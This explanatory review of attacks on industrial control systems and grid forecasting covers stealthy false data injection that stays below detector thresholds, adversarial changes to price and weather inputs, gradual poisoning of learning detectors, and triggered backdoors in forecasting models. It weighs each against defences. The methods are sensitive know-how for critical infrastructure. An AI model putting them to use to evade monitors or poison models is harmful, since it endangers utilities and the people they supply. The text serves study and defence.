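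But if the attacker holds the imbalance at exactly 0.2, S never leaves zero. The outflow meter could read 7.8 litres a second instead of 8 indefinitely, hiding 17.3 cubic metres of water a day. That is 2.5% of what the town uses, or 24 centimetres in the tank. A daily balance of all water pumped and delivered would reveal the loss only if the meters' calibration errors were clearly smaller than 2.5%.

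The detector does limit the damage. As long as S stays below the threshold, the imbalances cannot add up to more than the allowance for the whole period plus the threshold. The threshold of 3 corresponds to only 180 litres, so an undetected attacker can hide at most about 17.5 cubic metres on the first day, however the attack varies from minute to minute.

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposes judging a detector by how far an attacker who knows the detector can push the process per unit of time without raising an alarm. It compares this with the average time between false alarms. The usual test counts how many attacks from a fixed list a detector catches, but an attacker who knows the detector will choose one that it misses.

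At the waterworks, halving the allowance to 0.1 would halve the hidden water to 8.6 cubic metres a day. But with the assumed instruments, noise alone produces an average imbalance of about 0.14, so S would keep climbing and the alarm would go off every hour or two with no attacker present. The operator would have to buy better instruments to lower the ceiling on hidden water. Noise also reduces how much the attacker can hide, because it uses up part of the allowance.

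*Detection of Hidden Data Manipulations Using Statistical Steganalysis for Decision Support*, by Sokolov, Chepurna and colleagues, tested cumulative-sum and similar control charts on recorded attacks from the same Singapore plant. The charts' F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks caught, was 74.6% on all 36 attacks but 61.2% on the 12 that kept every reading within its normal range. Adding a check on the finest digits of the readings raised the score on those 12 attacks to 84.3%. Digital instruments report in fixed steps, which leave a regular pattern that forged values may disturb.

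These figures deserve some caution. Sokolov and colleagues define the normal range by a 30-day average, but Shibbir and Tosh list the plant's dataset as only 11 days long. Their charts also update the baseline as new data arrives, so a patient attacker might shift it by changing the readings slowly.

### Attackers and detectors that learn from data

Many newer detectors learn from past readings how a plant's sensors normally move together, instead of relying on a hand-written model of the plant. Attackers can learn these patterns too. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked detectors based on autoencoders and similar networks. Replaying old data often set off more alarms, because the replayed readings were inconsistent with the live ones unless the attacker controlled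 nearly all the sensors. The researchers therefore trained their own autoencoder to turn suspicious readings into normal-looking ones. On data from a water-distribution test plant, changing the readings from 4 of 82 sensors reduced the share of attack data that the detector flagged from 68% to 12%.

Xiao and Weng (2026) combined this with the result of Liu, Ning and Reiter in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*. They asked whether an attacker who does not have the grid's parameters can still produce readings that balance. They simulated six grids with 14 to 200 buses, recorded 1,440 snapshots of each, and trained an autoencoder on the snapshots with the general form of the power-flow equations built in. That form is the same for every grid, so only the numbers specific to each grid had to come from the data.

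The chi-squared test was set to pass 95% of genuine readings. It also passed 95.1% of the falsified readings, so it was no better than chance at telling the two apart. As Xiao and Weng increased the falsification from a tenth to three times its standard size, the pass rate fell from 97.0% to 92.4%. A learned detector did slightly worse than the chi-squared test at every size.

The attack depends on access to data and meters. It passed detection less often when Xiao and Weng cut the number of snapshots to 144. When they limited how many meters the attacker could change on the 14-bus grid, the pass rate fell slowly at first, then sharply once that limit was below a critical number. This supports the defenders' argument that linked measurements force an attacker to falsify many of them at once.

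A larger simulation seems to weaken that argument. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 300-bus grid using a year of real hourly demand from PJM, a US grid operator. Only 87 of the buses had sensors, and the attacker controlled between 9 and 87 of these sites. The attacker knew nothing about the grid's layout or its detectors and had only past readings from the compromised sites.

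Islam and colleagues used these readings to estimate roughly how power and voltage vary together. They then trained a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of neural networks. One network produced false readings that followed the estimated relations, while the other learned to tell them from real ones. Training the first network against the second made the false readings more realistic.

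Ten learned detectors, each trained on examples of this attack and seven others, missed an average of 84.3% of the falsified hours. They still missed 82.4% when only 9 sites were compromised, and the chi-squared test missed a similar share. One likely reason is that sensors were sparse, so fewer neighbouring readings could contradict the false ones. Each compromised site also reported several related quantities, which the attacker could change together.

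Limited access did reduce the damage. Islam and colleagues measured the error in the control centre's estimate of where demand was, by adding up the sizes of the errors at every bus and dividing by total demand. The figure was 16% with access to 9 sites and 31% with access to all 87. The errors mostly cancelled out across the grid, so total demand was off by only about 30 megawatts on average, and a check on the total would have revealed little. They did not simulate dispatch, the step in which the operator decides how much each power station should produce, so the experiment does not estimate costs or outages.

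The best learned detectors, which received the residuals of the power-flow equations as an extra input, caught most of the seven rival attacks. Crude random changes, for example, got past an ordinary graph neural network 90% of the time but past its physics-informed version only 5%. The strongest detector still missed 73.8% of the hours falsified by the new method.

That is a poor result for any single hour, but a real attack may have to last for days. The makers of such a detector set it to flag 5% of hours with genuine readings, so its operators would get about one false alarm a day in normal operation and about six alarms a day during a continuous attack. Someone who counted alarms over a few days, much as a cumulative-sum detector adds up residuals, would have a good chance of noticing the difference. Islam and colleagues did not test this, and it would work less well if the alarms came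 in clusters.

### Small changes that hide a large error

Some false readings cause a large error in the estimated state while barely changing any measurement. If the waterworks also had a shallow reservoir with a floor of 7,200 square metres, a hundred times that of the tank, one centimetre of depth there would hold 72 cubic metres, enough for two and a half hours of demand. An attacker could add that much to the planner's estimate of the water supply by raising the level reading by a centimetre, which might be no more than the height of the ripples on the surface.

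In a grid, attackers can look for combinations of voltage angles with the same property, so that Hc is close to zero even though c is large. Such a c lies almost in the null space of H. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection*, simulated such attacks on grids with 14 to 118 buses. During an attack on the measurements, the estimated state was off by more than 5%, while the ordinary residual stayed at about 0.00005.

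Their detector takes a window of recent measurements and separates the patterns that account for normal variation from those that contain only noise. At the waterworks, the inflow, outflow and gain can vary, but inflow minus outflow minus gain stays near zero, so that combination is the noise-only pattern. The detector calculates how much of each new set of readings falls into such patterns and flags the set if the amount is unusually large.

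Li and colleagues argue that a common preparation step spoils this method. Programmers often rescale each sensor's readings by that sensor's typical variation before analysing the data, and the rescaled inflow minus the rescaled outflow then no longer equals the rescaled gain. Li and colleagues instead divide each complete set of readings by a single number and subtract the average, which preserves this physical relation.

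The detector identified the attack period on all four grids, while Isolation Forest, a common anomaly detector, missed the attack on all of them. Two neural networks, both more advanced than Isolation Forest, performed comparably to the detector on the smallest grid. On larger grids, they had trouble locating the attack and raised false alarms after it had ended.

This success depends on the attacker's mistakes. Li and colleagues assume the attacker must estimate H from noisy historical data, so the false readings never balance perfectly. The defender's own estimate has similar errors, but subtracting the average removes most of their effect, and the attacker has no equivalent correction. The attacker therefore needs a more precise estimate than the defender does to stay hidden.

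Noise can hide an attack from the detector. The detector worked up to about the noise level of typical grid instruments, but with roughly eight times as much noise, an attacker could shift the state of the 14-bus grid by 5% unnoticed. An attacker with the exact H, such as an insider who can read the utility's grid model, would not need the noise. Altering readings by exactly Hc does not change the noise-only patterns, so catching this attacker would take a protected sensor, a trace on one of the hosts, or a deliberate test, such as stopping the pump for a minute to see whether the reported inflow also stops.

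## How small changes in demand and price data alter a plan

A false reading that passes every check does harm only if it changes a decision. A large falsification may leave the planner's schedule unchanged, while a much smaller one may alter it. Whether the schedule changes depends on how close the planner's alternatives are to each other and on whether the false number is a price or a quantity.

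### Two prices and a demand figure

Suppose the waterworks' planner has to run the pump in one of two hours. Electricity costs 48 euros per megawatt-hour in the first hour and 52 in the second, so the planner chooses the first. If an attacker adds 20 euros to both prices, an error of about 40%, the planner compares 68 with 72 and still chooses the first hour. If the attacker instead raises the first price by 3 euros and lowers the second by 3, the planner compares 51 with 49 and chooses the second hour. The waterworks then pays the true price of 52 euros instead of 48, losing 4 euros on every megawatt-hour shifted.

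The plan switches at the point where the two prices are equal. Changing each price by 1 euro is not enough to reach that point. Changing each by 30 euros goes far past it, but the loss is still 4 euros per megawatt-hour because the bill depends on the true prices. The easiest hours to swap are therefore those with similar prices, where a swap costs little.

This limits the loss. If the attacker can change each price by at most 3 euros, only hours whose true prices differ by 6 euros or less can swap places in the price order, so each shifted megawatt-hour costs at most 6 euros extra. The same limit per megawatt-hour, twice the largest price change, applies to a whole day's schedule if every possible schedule uses the same total energy. The total loss depends on the size of the plant. At an extra cost of 4 euros per megawatt-hour, a pump that draws 7 kilowatts loses about 3 cents in an hour,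 while a 100-megawatt electrolysis plant loses 400 euros.

A demand forecast that is too low leaves the tank short of water. Suppose the forecast for tomorrow is 7.6 litres a second but the town will draw 8, an understatement of 5%. The planner schedules 18.2 hours of pumping instead of the necessary 19.2, so after a day the tank holds 34.6 cubic metres less than intended and its level is 48 centimetres lower. If the planner always keeps 50 centimetres in reserve, the town still gets all its water. An understatement of 6% would lower the level by 58 centimetres and could run the tank dry, unless the planner revises its schedule during the day using true level readings.

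The planner looks for the cheapest schedule that satisfies constraints such as meeting demand and not overfilling the tank. A false price changes which schedule looks cheapest, so the result costs too much but still works, whereas a false demand figure changes the constraints, so the result may not work at all. This difference largely explains why some of the experiments below found modest losses and others found blackouts.

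### The attacker's problem

Planners usually rely on forecasts, so researchers mostly study attackers who alter the data that a forecasting model reads. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, state the problem in its usual form. Let f be the trained model, x its true inputs, Δx the attacker's change to them, and y the correct forecast for each hour t. The attacker then tries to

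maximise Σ (y_t − f(x + Δx)_t)², subject to ‖Δx‖ ≤ ε

The sum is the total of the squared forecast errors over the day. The bound ε limits the size of the change, often by limiting the largest change to any single input. This limit is a stand-in for stealth, on the assumption that people and detectors are less likely to notice smaller changes.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the forecast as wrong as possible in any direction. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular false forecast, then looks for the permitted change that brings the model's output closest to it. A forecast 20 euros too high in every hour would be a success for an untargeted attacker but useless to someone who wants the waterworks to pump at the wrong time.

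Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each input affects the forecast. A black-box attacker without them must estimate these effects, either by sending the model many slightly different inputs or by training a substitute model on similar data.

### False price forecasts in industrial scheduling

Shifting electricity use to cheaper hours, as the waterworks does, is a form of demand response. Kortmann and Cramer tested how an attacker's interference with the price forecast affects the savings. They used German day-ahead prices from 2023 and 2024 and set aside November 2024 for testing. Their forecaster was a small convolutional neural network, a type of model that detects local patterns in its input. It predicted the next day's 24 hourly prices from the previous day's prices and from forecasts of demand,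 wind power and solar power.

A generalised process model, which represents a simplified factory with adjustable settings, then turned the prices into a schedule. The factory has to make the same amount of product every day, can store three hours' worth, and cannot run below half its normal power. Kortmann and Cramer varied its maximum power from 5% to 50% above normal. The waterworks is similar, with a pump that delivers 25% more than average demand and a tank that holds ten hours' worth.

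Without an attack, flexible scheduling cut electricity costs by 3.2% at the smallest margin and 8.3% at the largest, compared with running at constant power.

Kortmann and Cramer then compared an untargeted attack with a targeted one that they call the mirror attack. The mirror attack pushes the price data toward the day's price curve flipped around its average, with the swings tripled. For true prices of 48 and 52, the target would be 56 and 44. The attacker rarely reaches the target within the permitted change, but any movement toward it makes expensive hours look cheaper and cheap ones more expensive.

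The researchers plotted the altered inputs for one day in November to set a limit on how large an attack could be and still go unnoticed. They judged that a person would easily spot changes above an attack rate of 0.1, where a rate of 1 corresponds to changes of about one standard deviation (the typical spread of the data). They also removed physically impossible values, such as solar power at night.

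Plants kept about 90% of their savings from demand response under attacks within this limit, so a plant that would have saved 8.3% would still save about 7.5%. At a rate of 0.5, the mirror attack eliminated the savings of the most flexible plants, but it also put obvious jumps in the wind forecast. The untargeted attack left more than 70% of the savings at that rate, even though its forecast errors were two to three times as large as the mirror attack's.

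The untargeted attack did less harm because it tended to move the whole price curve up or down, like the attacker who adds 20 euros to both hours. The factory uses the same total energy under every schedule, so adding a fixed amount to every price raises the cost of every schedule equally, and the cheapest one stays the cheapest. The mirror attack left the average price roughly right but changed the hourly prices relative to each other.

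Geometrically, the permitted schedules form a solid with flat faces, and the cheapest schedule lies at one of its corners. False prices can change only the direction in which costs fall, not the solid itself, so the best corner stays the same until the change is large enough to favour another. Kortmann and Cramer checked this explanation by counting how many of the variables that define the best corner changed during an attack. The mirror attack changed more of them than the untargeted attack.

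They also adjusted the model to resemble four real types of electrolysis plant. The table shows the results of the mirror attack for November 2024.

| Plant | Saving without an attack | Lost at a rate of 0.1 | Lost at a rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

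At the stealth limit, the plants lost between 4% and 7% of their savings. At the highest rate, the aluminium plant would have done better to run at constant power, regardless of prices. In the summer months, the simplified factory still saved money even at the highest rate, because solar power shaped the daily price curve so strongly that the attack could not easily reverse it. In winter, its savings fell to around zero.

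Some of Kortmann and Cramer's assumptions favour the attacker. Their attacker knows every parameter of the forecaster and can alter all of its inputs together, which they acknowledge is hard to achieve in practice. The inputs in their experiment also come from a public website of the European grid operators, so a plant could download a second copy and compare the two.

Other assumptions make the plant look safer than it may be. The mirror attack is a simple rule of thumb, and Kortmann and Cramer expect that a more sophisticated target could cause larger losses. Their stealth limit assumes that someone looks at the inputs. Where data goes straight from a download into the forecaster, nobody may be looking, though an automated detector, which they did not test, might catch changes well below 0.1. An attacker who can alter the finished forecast on its way to the planner could swap the prices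 without knowing anything about the model. The 90% figure is therefore good evidence about subtle changes to a forecaster's inputs, but no guarantee for the schedule as a whole.

Other work supports the finding that forecast error is a poor guide to damage. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies backdoors planted during training, but it also tests an attack that alters a forecaster's inputs specifically to raise costs. In simulations of local grids, operating schedules based on the attacked forecaster cost on average 10.3% more than the best possible schedule, compared with 1.3% more for an unattacked forecaster. Some of that difference may come from the forecasters themselves, because the attacked one was an older, less accurate type.

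The same gap between accuracy and cost also appears without an attack. In *RL-PaO*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a forecaster partly on the cost of the schedules its predictions produced. For day-ahead energy scheduling, this cut the average annual cost by 25% compared with the usual method of predicting first and optimising afterwards. They chose their best models using the same year of data they used to report this result, so the true gain is probably smaller.

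### False weather and the demand forecast

Falsifying price data mostly wastes the victim's money. To cause a physical shortage, an attacker can distort the demand forecast, for example by falsifying the weather data it uses. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, showed how much a change of a few degrees can affect such a forecast. They trained three kinds of neural network to forecast electricity demand in Switzerland from past demand, the calendar and temperature forecasts for major cities. With correct data, the networks' average error was between 1.5% and 1.7%.

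The attacker could change only the temperatures and did not know the models' parameters. Changes of up to 4 degrees Fahrenheit (2.2 degrees Celsius) raised the average forecast error to between 9% and 13%. Even a change of 1 degree Fahrenheit moved the forecast by more than 500 megawatts in some hours, in a country where demand was typically between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts.

Chen and colleagues then used the false forecasts to schedule a simplified power system with seven generators. When the forecast was too high, the operator started unneeded generators, and on some days the extra cost equalled that of four to five hours of normal operation. When the forecast was too low, the operator left needed generators off. In one example, an error of about 1,000 megawatts kept a 1,500-megawatt generator off the schedule, and the remaining generators could not meet demand at midday.

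A generator is either on or off, so this decision has a boundary much like the one between the two pumping hours. But crossing this boundary creates a shortage, and the limit on losses from false prices does not apply. In a 70-day simulation with changes of up to 4 degrees Fahrenheit to the temperature data, the operator had to cut off some customers on 19 to 22 days, depending on the method of attack.

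A follow-up study, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), also modelled power lines. It used a standard test grid with 14 buses and enough generators to supply more than one and a half times the yearly peak. With correct forecasts, nobody lost power on any of the 122 test days. An attacker who knew the grid's layout and could change the temperature data by 5 degrees Fahrenheit caused power cuts on more than 100 days. Falsifying the demand forecast for a single bus was enough to cause cuts on more than 40 days. The spare generators did not prevent these cuts, because generators cannot help unless the operator has scheduled them.

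The simulations probably overstate the danger to a real country. The simulated operator plans once a day, holds a reserve of only 3%, and cannot start another generator when demand is higher than forecast. Real operators update their forecasts during the day and can often buy power from their neighbours. In the first study, Chen and colleagues also let the attacker train a substitute model on the same data as the real one, and note that different data could weaken the attack.

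### Restoring power after a blackout

A grid has much less room for error while recovering from a blackout. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated a 123-bus local grid that engineers divide into four small independent grids, or microgrids, and reconnect in stages. A neural network forecasts customer demand at each stage, and an optimiser uses these forecasts to plan the sequence. Chao and colleagues then checked whether each stage would work with the true demand.

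The attacker changed only the few weather values that most affected the forecast, whereas a standard attack spread its changes more widely. With only ten altered values, the focused attack increased the forecast error 2.4 times as much as the standard attack for one type of network and 3.4 times as much for another.

The four microgrids reacted very differently:

| Microgrid | Fewest altered weather values that caused a failure | Share of demand left without power |
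|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 22% |
| 3 | 8 | 1% |
| 4 | 4 | 81% |

In a run with eight altered values, the forecast for the fourth microgrid was off by 22 kilowatts out of 2,844, less than 1%, at the stage where it failed. An error of 21 kilowatts at the previous stage, more than 3% of demand at the time, had done no harm.

The difference came from how far the power sources could adjust. Most had to deliver the fixed amount in the plan, so only grid-forming inverters could make up any mismatch. At the first stage, these inverters could run at any output up to their maximum. From the second stage on, the simulation limited how much their output could change between stages, to keep the frequency stable. An error of 22 kilowatts exceeded that limit. Chao and colleagues suggest that planners give the fixed sources a larger share of the early load, so that the adjustable ones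 have spare capacity later.

The 81% figure may overstate the effect in practice, because the simulation counts a whole stage as a failure if the plan cannot meet the true demand exactly. A real crew might be able to leave a few buildings disconnected for another hour and carry on with the rest. The more robust result is that an error of less than 1%, which would hardly matter on an ordinary day, can make a recovery plan unworkable. The attacker also has to have the false weather data in place during a blackout.

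### How realistic the access is

The weather attacks all assume that someone can alter the data a utility receives. An attacker could alter it at the weather service, on the connection, or on the utility's own computers. A false forecast at the weather service would reach every customer, and some of them would probably notice. Chao and colleagues argue that weather data often lacks rigorous cryptographic authentication. Where TLS protects the connection, the attacker would have to break into one end. Someone inside the utility's network may have more direct ways to cause harm.

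Attacking the weather model itself is even harder. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) describes an attempt to steer the predicted path of a tropical cyclone by altering an AI weather model's starting observations. The attacker can change only a short window of observations, and the effect has to persist through a much longer forecast. An attacker who changes the finished forecast avoids this problem.

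Black-box attackers also need a way to study the utility's demand model. Chen and colleagues note that some companies sell demand forecasting as an online service, which a customer can query. But the method takes many queries. The model in the restoration study uses 72 hours of data with four weather values for each hour, so testing every value in both directions takes 576 queries, and the attacker has to repeat this at every step. A provider that watches for unusual use could notice, and an outsider could not query a model that runs only inside the utility.

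The size of the temperature changes is more plausible. Two unaltered forecasts for the next day can easily differ by a couple of degrees Celsius, so comparing them would not reliably expose a single false value. Comparing forecasts with the temperatures that followed would work better over time, because forecasts that were always wrong in the direction that lowers expected demand would stand out after a few weeks. None of the weather experiments included either check. Chen and colleagues relied on the altered temperature curve looking similar to the original.

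Attackers can also alter demand data through household electricity meters, which are much easier to reach than a utility's server, although each has little influence on the total. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls some of the meters and can query the forecaster, and it tests detectors against such attacks. The anomaly detection built into TimeGPT, a commercial forecasting model, achieved F1 scores of only 15% to 32% against two kinds of attack on three sets of consumption data. The best version of Shi and colleagues' purpose-built detector scored between 92% and 100%.

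The attacks in this test made large changes to the readings. On two of the three datasets, even the milder attack changed them by roughly one and a half times their normal spread. That is more than ten times the limit above which Kortmann and Cramer considered a change visible to a person, although the two studies scale their data differently. A stealth limit is therefore of little use without knowing who or what checks the data. The purpose-built detector scored well, but Shi and colleagues trained it on labelled examples of genuine and falsified data, so an attacker with a new method might do better against it.

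Shi and colleagues also repaired suspicious data instead of just rejecting it, so the forecaster always had data to use. Their program looks up a similar period in the same customer's history and uses it to decide how strongly to smooth the suspicious readings. This normally removed 62% of the distortion, but only 29% during rare events, for which the history contained few good matches. Utilities most need accurate forecasts during these events. The study measured errors in data and forecasts, so it does not show how much money or power the repairs would have saved.

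### Maintenance forecasts and learned controllers

Predictive maintenance also depends on thresholds. Suppose the waterworks replaces a pump's bearing when a model predicts that the bearing has less than 30 days left. Falsified vibration readings that lower the prediction from 200 days to 150 don't change the plan, but readings that raise it from 29 to 31 postpone the replacement. If the attacker can keep the prediction above 30 as the bearing wears out, the pump will eventually fail while in service.

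Researchers have shown that such predictions are easy to distort, but have said less about the consequences. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes work by Basak and colleagues, who found patterns of small sensor changes that distort predictions of the remaining life of jet engines. Patterns made for one model also worked on others. Later researchers developed more attacks and trained models to resist them. But *ConfGuard* reports finding no earlier study that followed such an attack through an AI agent to the maintenance order and measured how the order changed. A 20-day prediction error could wreck an engine or make no difference, depending on the margin the maintenance team allows.

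Some controllers have no separate forecast or schedule for an attacker to distort. A program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) turns sensor readings directly into actions. *MDRC* (2026) considers a program of this kind that controls traffic lights. The attacker can change the readings before they reach the controller, but not the controller itself. One version of the attacker adds random errors. Another can query the controller, observe the resulting action, and search for the boundary where a small change in the readings leads to a different action. These changes can pass for ordinary sensor noise.

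Such attacks may also be harder to detect. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an attacker who drives a system towards failure while feeding its controller readings that suggest safe and stable operation. The controller has learned which actions earn rewards but has no explicit model of the process, so it produces no residual to check. An operator can compensate by running a separate process model, such as the waterworks' water balance, alongside the controller.

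## Poisoning the data from which models learn

Poisoning, unlike input manipulation, leaves an error in the model that lasts until someone retrains it on correct data. The waterworks' demand model learns from readings in the historian. Software averages the outflow by the hour, adds the weather and the calendar, and splits the result into training examples of past values and the demand that followed. These examples overlap, so if each one covers a week of hourly readings and the day after it, one false hourly reading appears in 192 of them, sometimes as an input and sometimes as the answer the model should learn.

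Engineers retrain such models regularly, because a town grows and its habits change. Each retraining gives an attacker another chance to influence the model. *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed attacks on power-grid models and found that researchers had studied poisoning much less than input manipulation, because they tended to assume that training was secure.

Some poisoning makes a model less accurate everywhere. The waterworks would probably notice this within weeks, since it can compare each forecast with the demand that followed. An ordinary accuracy test can easily miss a backdoor, which acts only in response to a trigger, such as a certain pattern in the inflow readings, or during hours the attacker has chosen.

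### Moving a baseline two units at a time

The simplest model that learns from new data is a running baseline. Suppose the waterworks updates its estimate of normal demand once a day:

new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × new reading

The software accepts a reading only if it is within 2 m³/h of the current baseline. The town's true demand is 8 litres a second, or 28.8 m³/h. The software would reject a false reading of 100 m³/h, but an attacker who always reports 2 m³/h more than the current baseline raises it by 0.2 m³/h a day. After 50 days the baseline has risen from 28.8 to 38.8 m³/h, and every reading has been within the tolerance. The pump can deliver only 36 m³/h, so the planner would try to run it around the clock, however expensive the power.

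After 11 days the baseline is 2.2 units too high, so the town's true demand falls outside the tolerance and the software starts rejecting it as an outlier. If the attacker stops then and demand stays at 28.8, the baseline never recovers. If the attacker stops after five days, the software still accepts true readings, which halve the error in about a week.

A smaller tolerance slows the attack, but it may also reject genuine demand in a hot week. The water balance is a better check, because even the first false reading is 0.56 litres a second too high and the chi-squared test described earlier allows an imbalance of only 0.34. To pass it, the attacker would also have to falsify the inflow or the level, which an insider with access to the historian could do.

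In 2007 a paper mill in Maine exploited a similar baseline using only true meter readings. The regional grid operator paid large customers to use less electricity than their baseline. According to the *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) from FERC, the US energy regulator, the mill turned down its own generator during the five working days that set its initial baseline. Its purchases from the grid rose from about 16 megawatts to 19, which cost it about $10,000 extra. It then returned to normal operation and collected about $379,000 for reductions that didn't happen.

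The grid operator's updates with new meter data should have corrected the baseline, but FERC's *Petition for an Order Affirming* (2013) explains that the operator left out any day on which it had accepted an offer to cut consumption, because such days were not typical. The mill made the lowest permitted offer almost every working day, and the operator almost always accepted. In six months the baseline changed only nine times and fell from 19.4 megawatts to 17.7. FERC ordered a $5 million penalty, which the mill did not pay, and the case was settled under FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016). Signatures on the meter readings would not have helped, because the readings were genuine.

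### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

Operators also retrain attack detectors as a plant changes. A common precaution is to retrain only on data that raised no alarm, but this has the same weakness as the tolerance of 2 units.

Early results were reassuring. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested an attacker who controlled one sensor and had full knowledge of an autoencoder that monitored data from the Singapore water-treatment plant. The attacker fed the autoencoder readings that moved gradually from normal towards a planned attack, such as reporting a low level in a full tank. None of the ten attacks worked at full strength. Weakened versions of four did, but adding related sensors stopped three of these and lowering the alarm threshold stopped the fourth.

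Later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) reported more success in poisoning detectors. The researchers concealed all seven attacks they tried from a detector that examined two readings at a time, and six of the seven from detectors that examined 10 to 30. They may have done better partly because they now recreated the attacks on normal data instead of using the original recordings.

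They also found that two detectors with different window lengths were much harder to poison than one. On artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoned samples to conceal a large attack from one detector and 5 to conceal it from the other, but 62 to conceal it from both.

A real plant also reacts to false readings. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, repeated the attack on a simulated chemical plant. The controllers' responses to the poison showed up in other sensors and could set off the detector, and the poison could shut the plant down before the attacker was ready. The attacker therefore needed two extra models, one to predict the plant's response and one to predict a shutdown. In separate tests of 70 configurations, poison designed for an autoencoder never concealed the attack from a different type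 of network. This failure is a substantial limitation because the attacker in these studies usually knows the detector completely.

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) raises the concern that gradual drift can do damage before a detector has seen enough data. In its simulations, detectors never flagged drift below a certain strength. Stronger drift made a hopping robot fall over within about 30 steps, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. The operator of a water tank would have more time to respond.

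### Poisoning a shared forecasting model

Some forecasting models are trained through federated learning. Each building trains a model on its own data and sends only the model's parameters to a server, which averages them and returns the result. This protects residents' privacy, but it also prevents the server's operator from inspecting the data for signs of poisoning.

Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues tested this arrangement at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks* (2026). They used half-hourly data from 20 Australian homes to forecast electricity consumption, solar output and net demand (consumption minus solar output). They paired the homes and made one in each pair hostile.

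The hostile home altered its energy readings either by adding random noise or by applying changes from a generator, a neural network trained to make a stand-in forecaster as wrong as possible. It altered the whole day's readings for general poisoning, but only those between 10:30 and 12:30 for the backdoor. The table shows how much the forecast error rose for the honest homes at the largest permitted change. The backdoor figures cover only the targeted two hours.

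| Forecast | Poisoning, random | Poisoning, generated | Backdoor, random | Backdoor, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 20% | 46% | 14% | 9% |
| Solar output | 41% | 131% | 18% | 48% |
| Net demand | 27% | 27% | 24% | 26% |

The largest increases, 131% and 48%, are for solar output. Sievers and colleagues suggest that solar output follows a similar pattern at every home, so changes designed for one home also work on the others. Generated changes were not always more harmful than random noise. They did no more damage to the poisoned forecasts of net demand, and less to the consumption forecasts under the backdoor attack.

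The solar backdoor was also poorly hidden, because it raised the error outside the targeted hours by 25%, compared with only 2% for the consumption backdoor.

This was a deliberately severe test. The hostile home supplied half of each average, and the largest changes were about eight to thirteen times the usual forecast error. In groups of five, generated poisoning raised the consumption error by only 1% but still raised the solar error by 35%.

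### Backdoors with a trigger

A backdoor activated by a trigger lets the attacker choose when it acts, unlike one tied to the clock, which acts every day. *TimeGuard* (2026) describes a 2024 attack called BackTime as the first to plant a triggered backdoor in a forecasting model.

The attacker can disguise the trigger but still has to teach the model the false response. Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, express this mathematically. Let X be the recent history, Y₀ the values that would naturally follow it, and Δ the attacker's change to those values in the training data. T is 1 if the history contains the trigger. A model f that minimises squared error learns the average outcome for each history, so

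f(X, 1) − E[Y₀ | X, T = 1] = E[Δ | X, T = 1]

where E stands for the average. The left side is the error in the forecast after a trigger, and the right side is the attacker's average change. If the changes average zero for every history that contains the trigger, there is no backdoor.

An attacker might want the waterworks' model to forecast demand 2 litres a second too low whenever a small ripple appears in the inflow readings. The training data must then contain several such ripples, each followed by recorded demand that is on average 2 litres a second too low. Each repetition strengthens the association the model learns, but also gives the defender more evidence of tampering.

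Obioma and colleagues' defence searches for unusual stretches of data that resemble each other more than the same hours on other days do. It then rebuilds the suspicious channels from the others before training. Across five datasets of traffic, weather and electricity readings, the BackTime trigger raised the attacker's success rate by an average of 64 percentage points without the defence and about 1 point with it. Even when attackers knew the defence and tested their poison against it, the defence found 351 of the 352 channels they altered.

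The method assumes that most channels are clean and that the clean channels can predict the altered ones. If the outflow reading were false, the waterworks could calculate the true outflow from the inflow and the level, but not if the attacker had changed two of the three readings.

### Failures that an average hides

An attacker can also target rare cases without any trigger. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a neural network to recognise six kinds of vehicle from about 9,600 sound clips recorded at junctions in Melbourne. When Dahme relabelled 48 truck clips as cars, the network classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The 48 clips were 0.5% of the data but about a quarter of the truck clips used for training.

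Trucks made up 2.7% of the clips, so getting every truck wrong could lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. The 95.7% figure deserves some caution because overall accuracy did not change. If the original network recognised most trucks, losing them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Either chance differences between training runs hid the loss, or the original network already missed many trucks, although Dahme reports that it classified almost none of them as cars.

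Measuring accuracy separately for each class would expose the attack. The waterworks could likewise check its forecasts for the ten hottest days of the year separately. If poisoning raised the error on those days from 2% to 20%, the average error for the year would rise by only half a percentage point.

### Defences that need no cryptography

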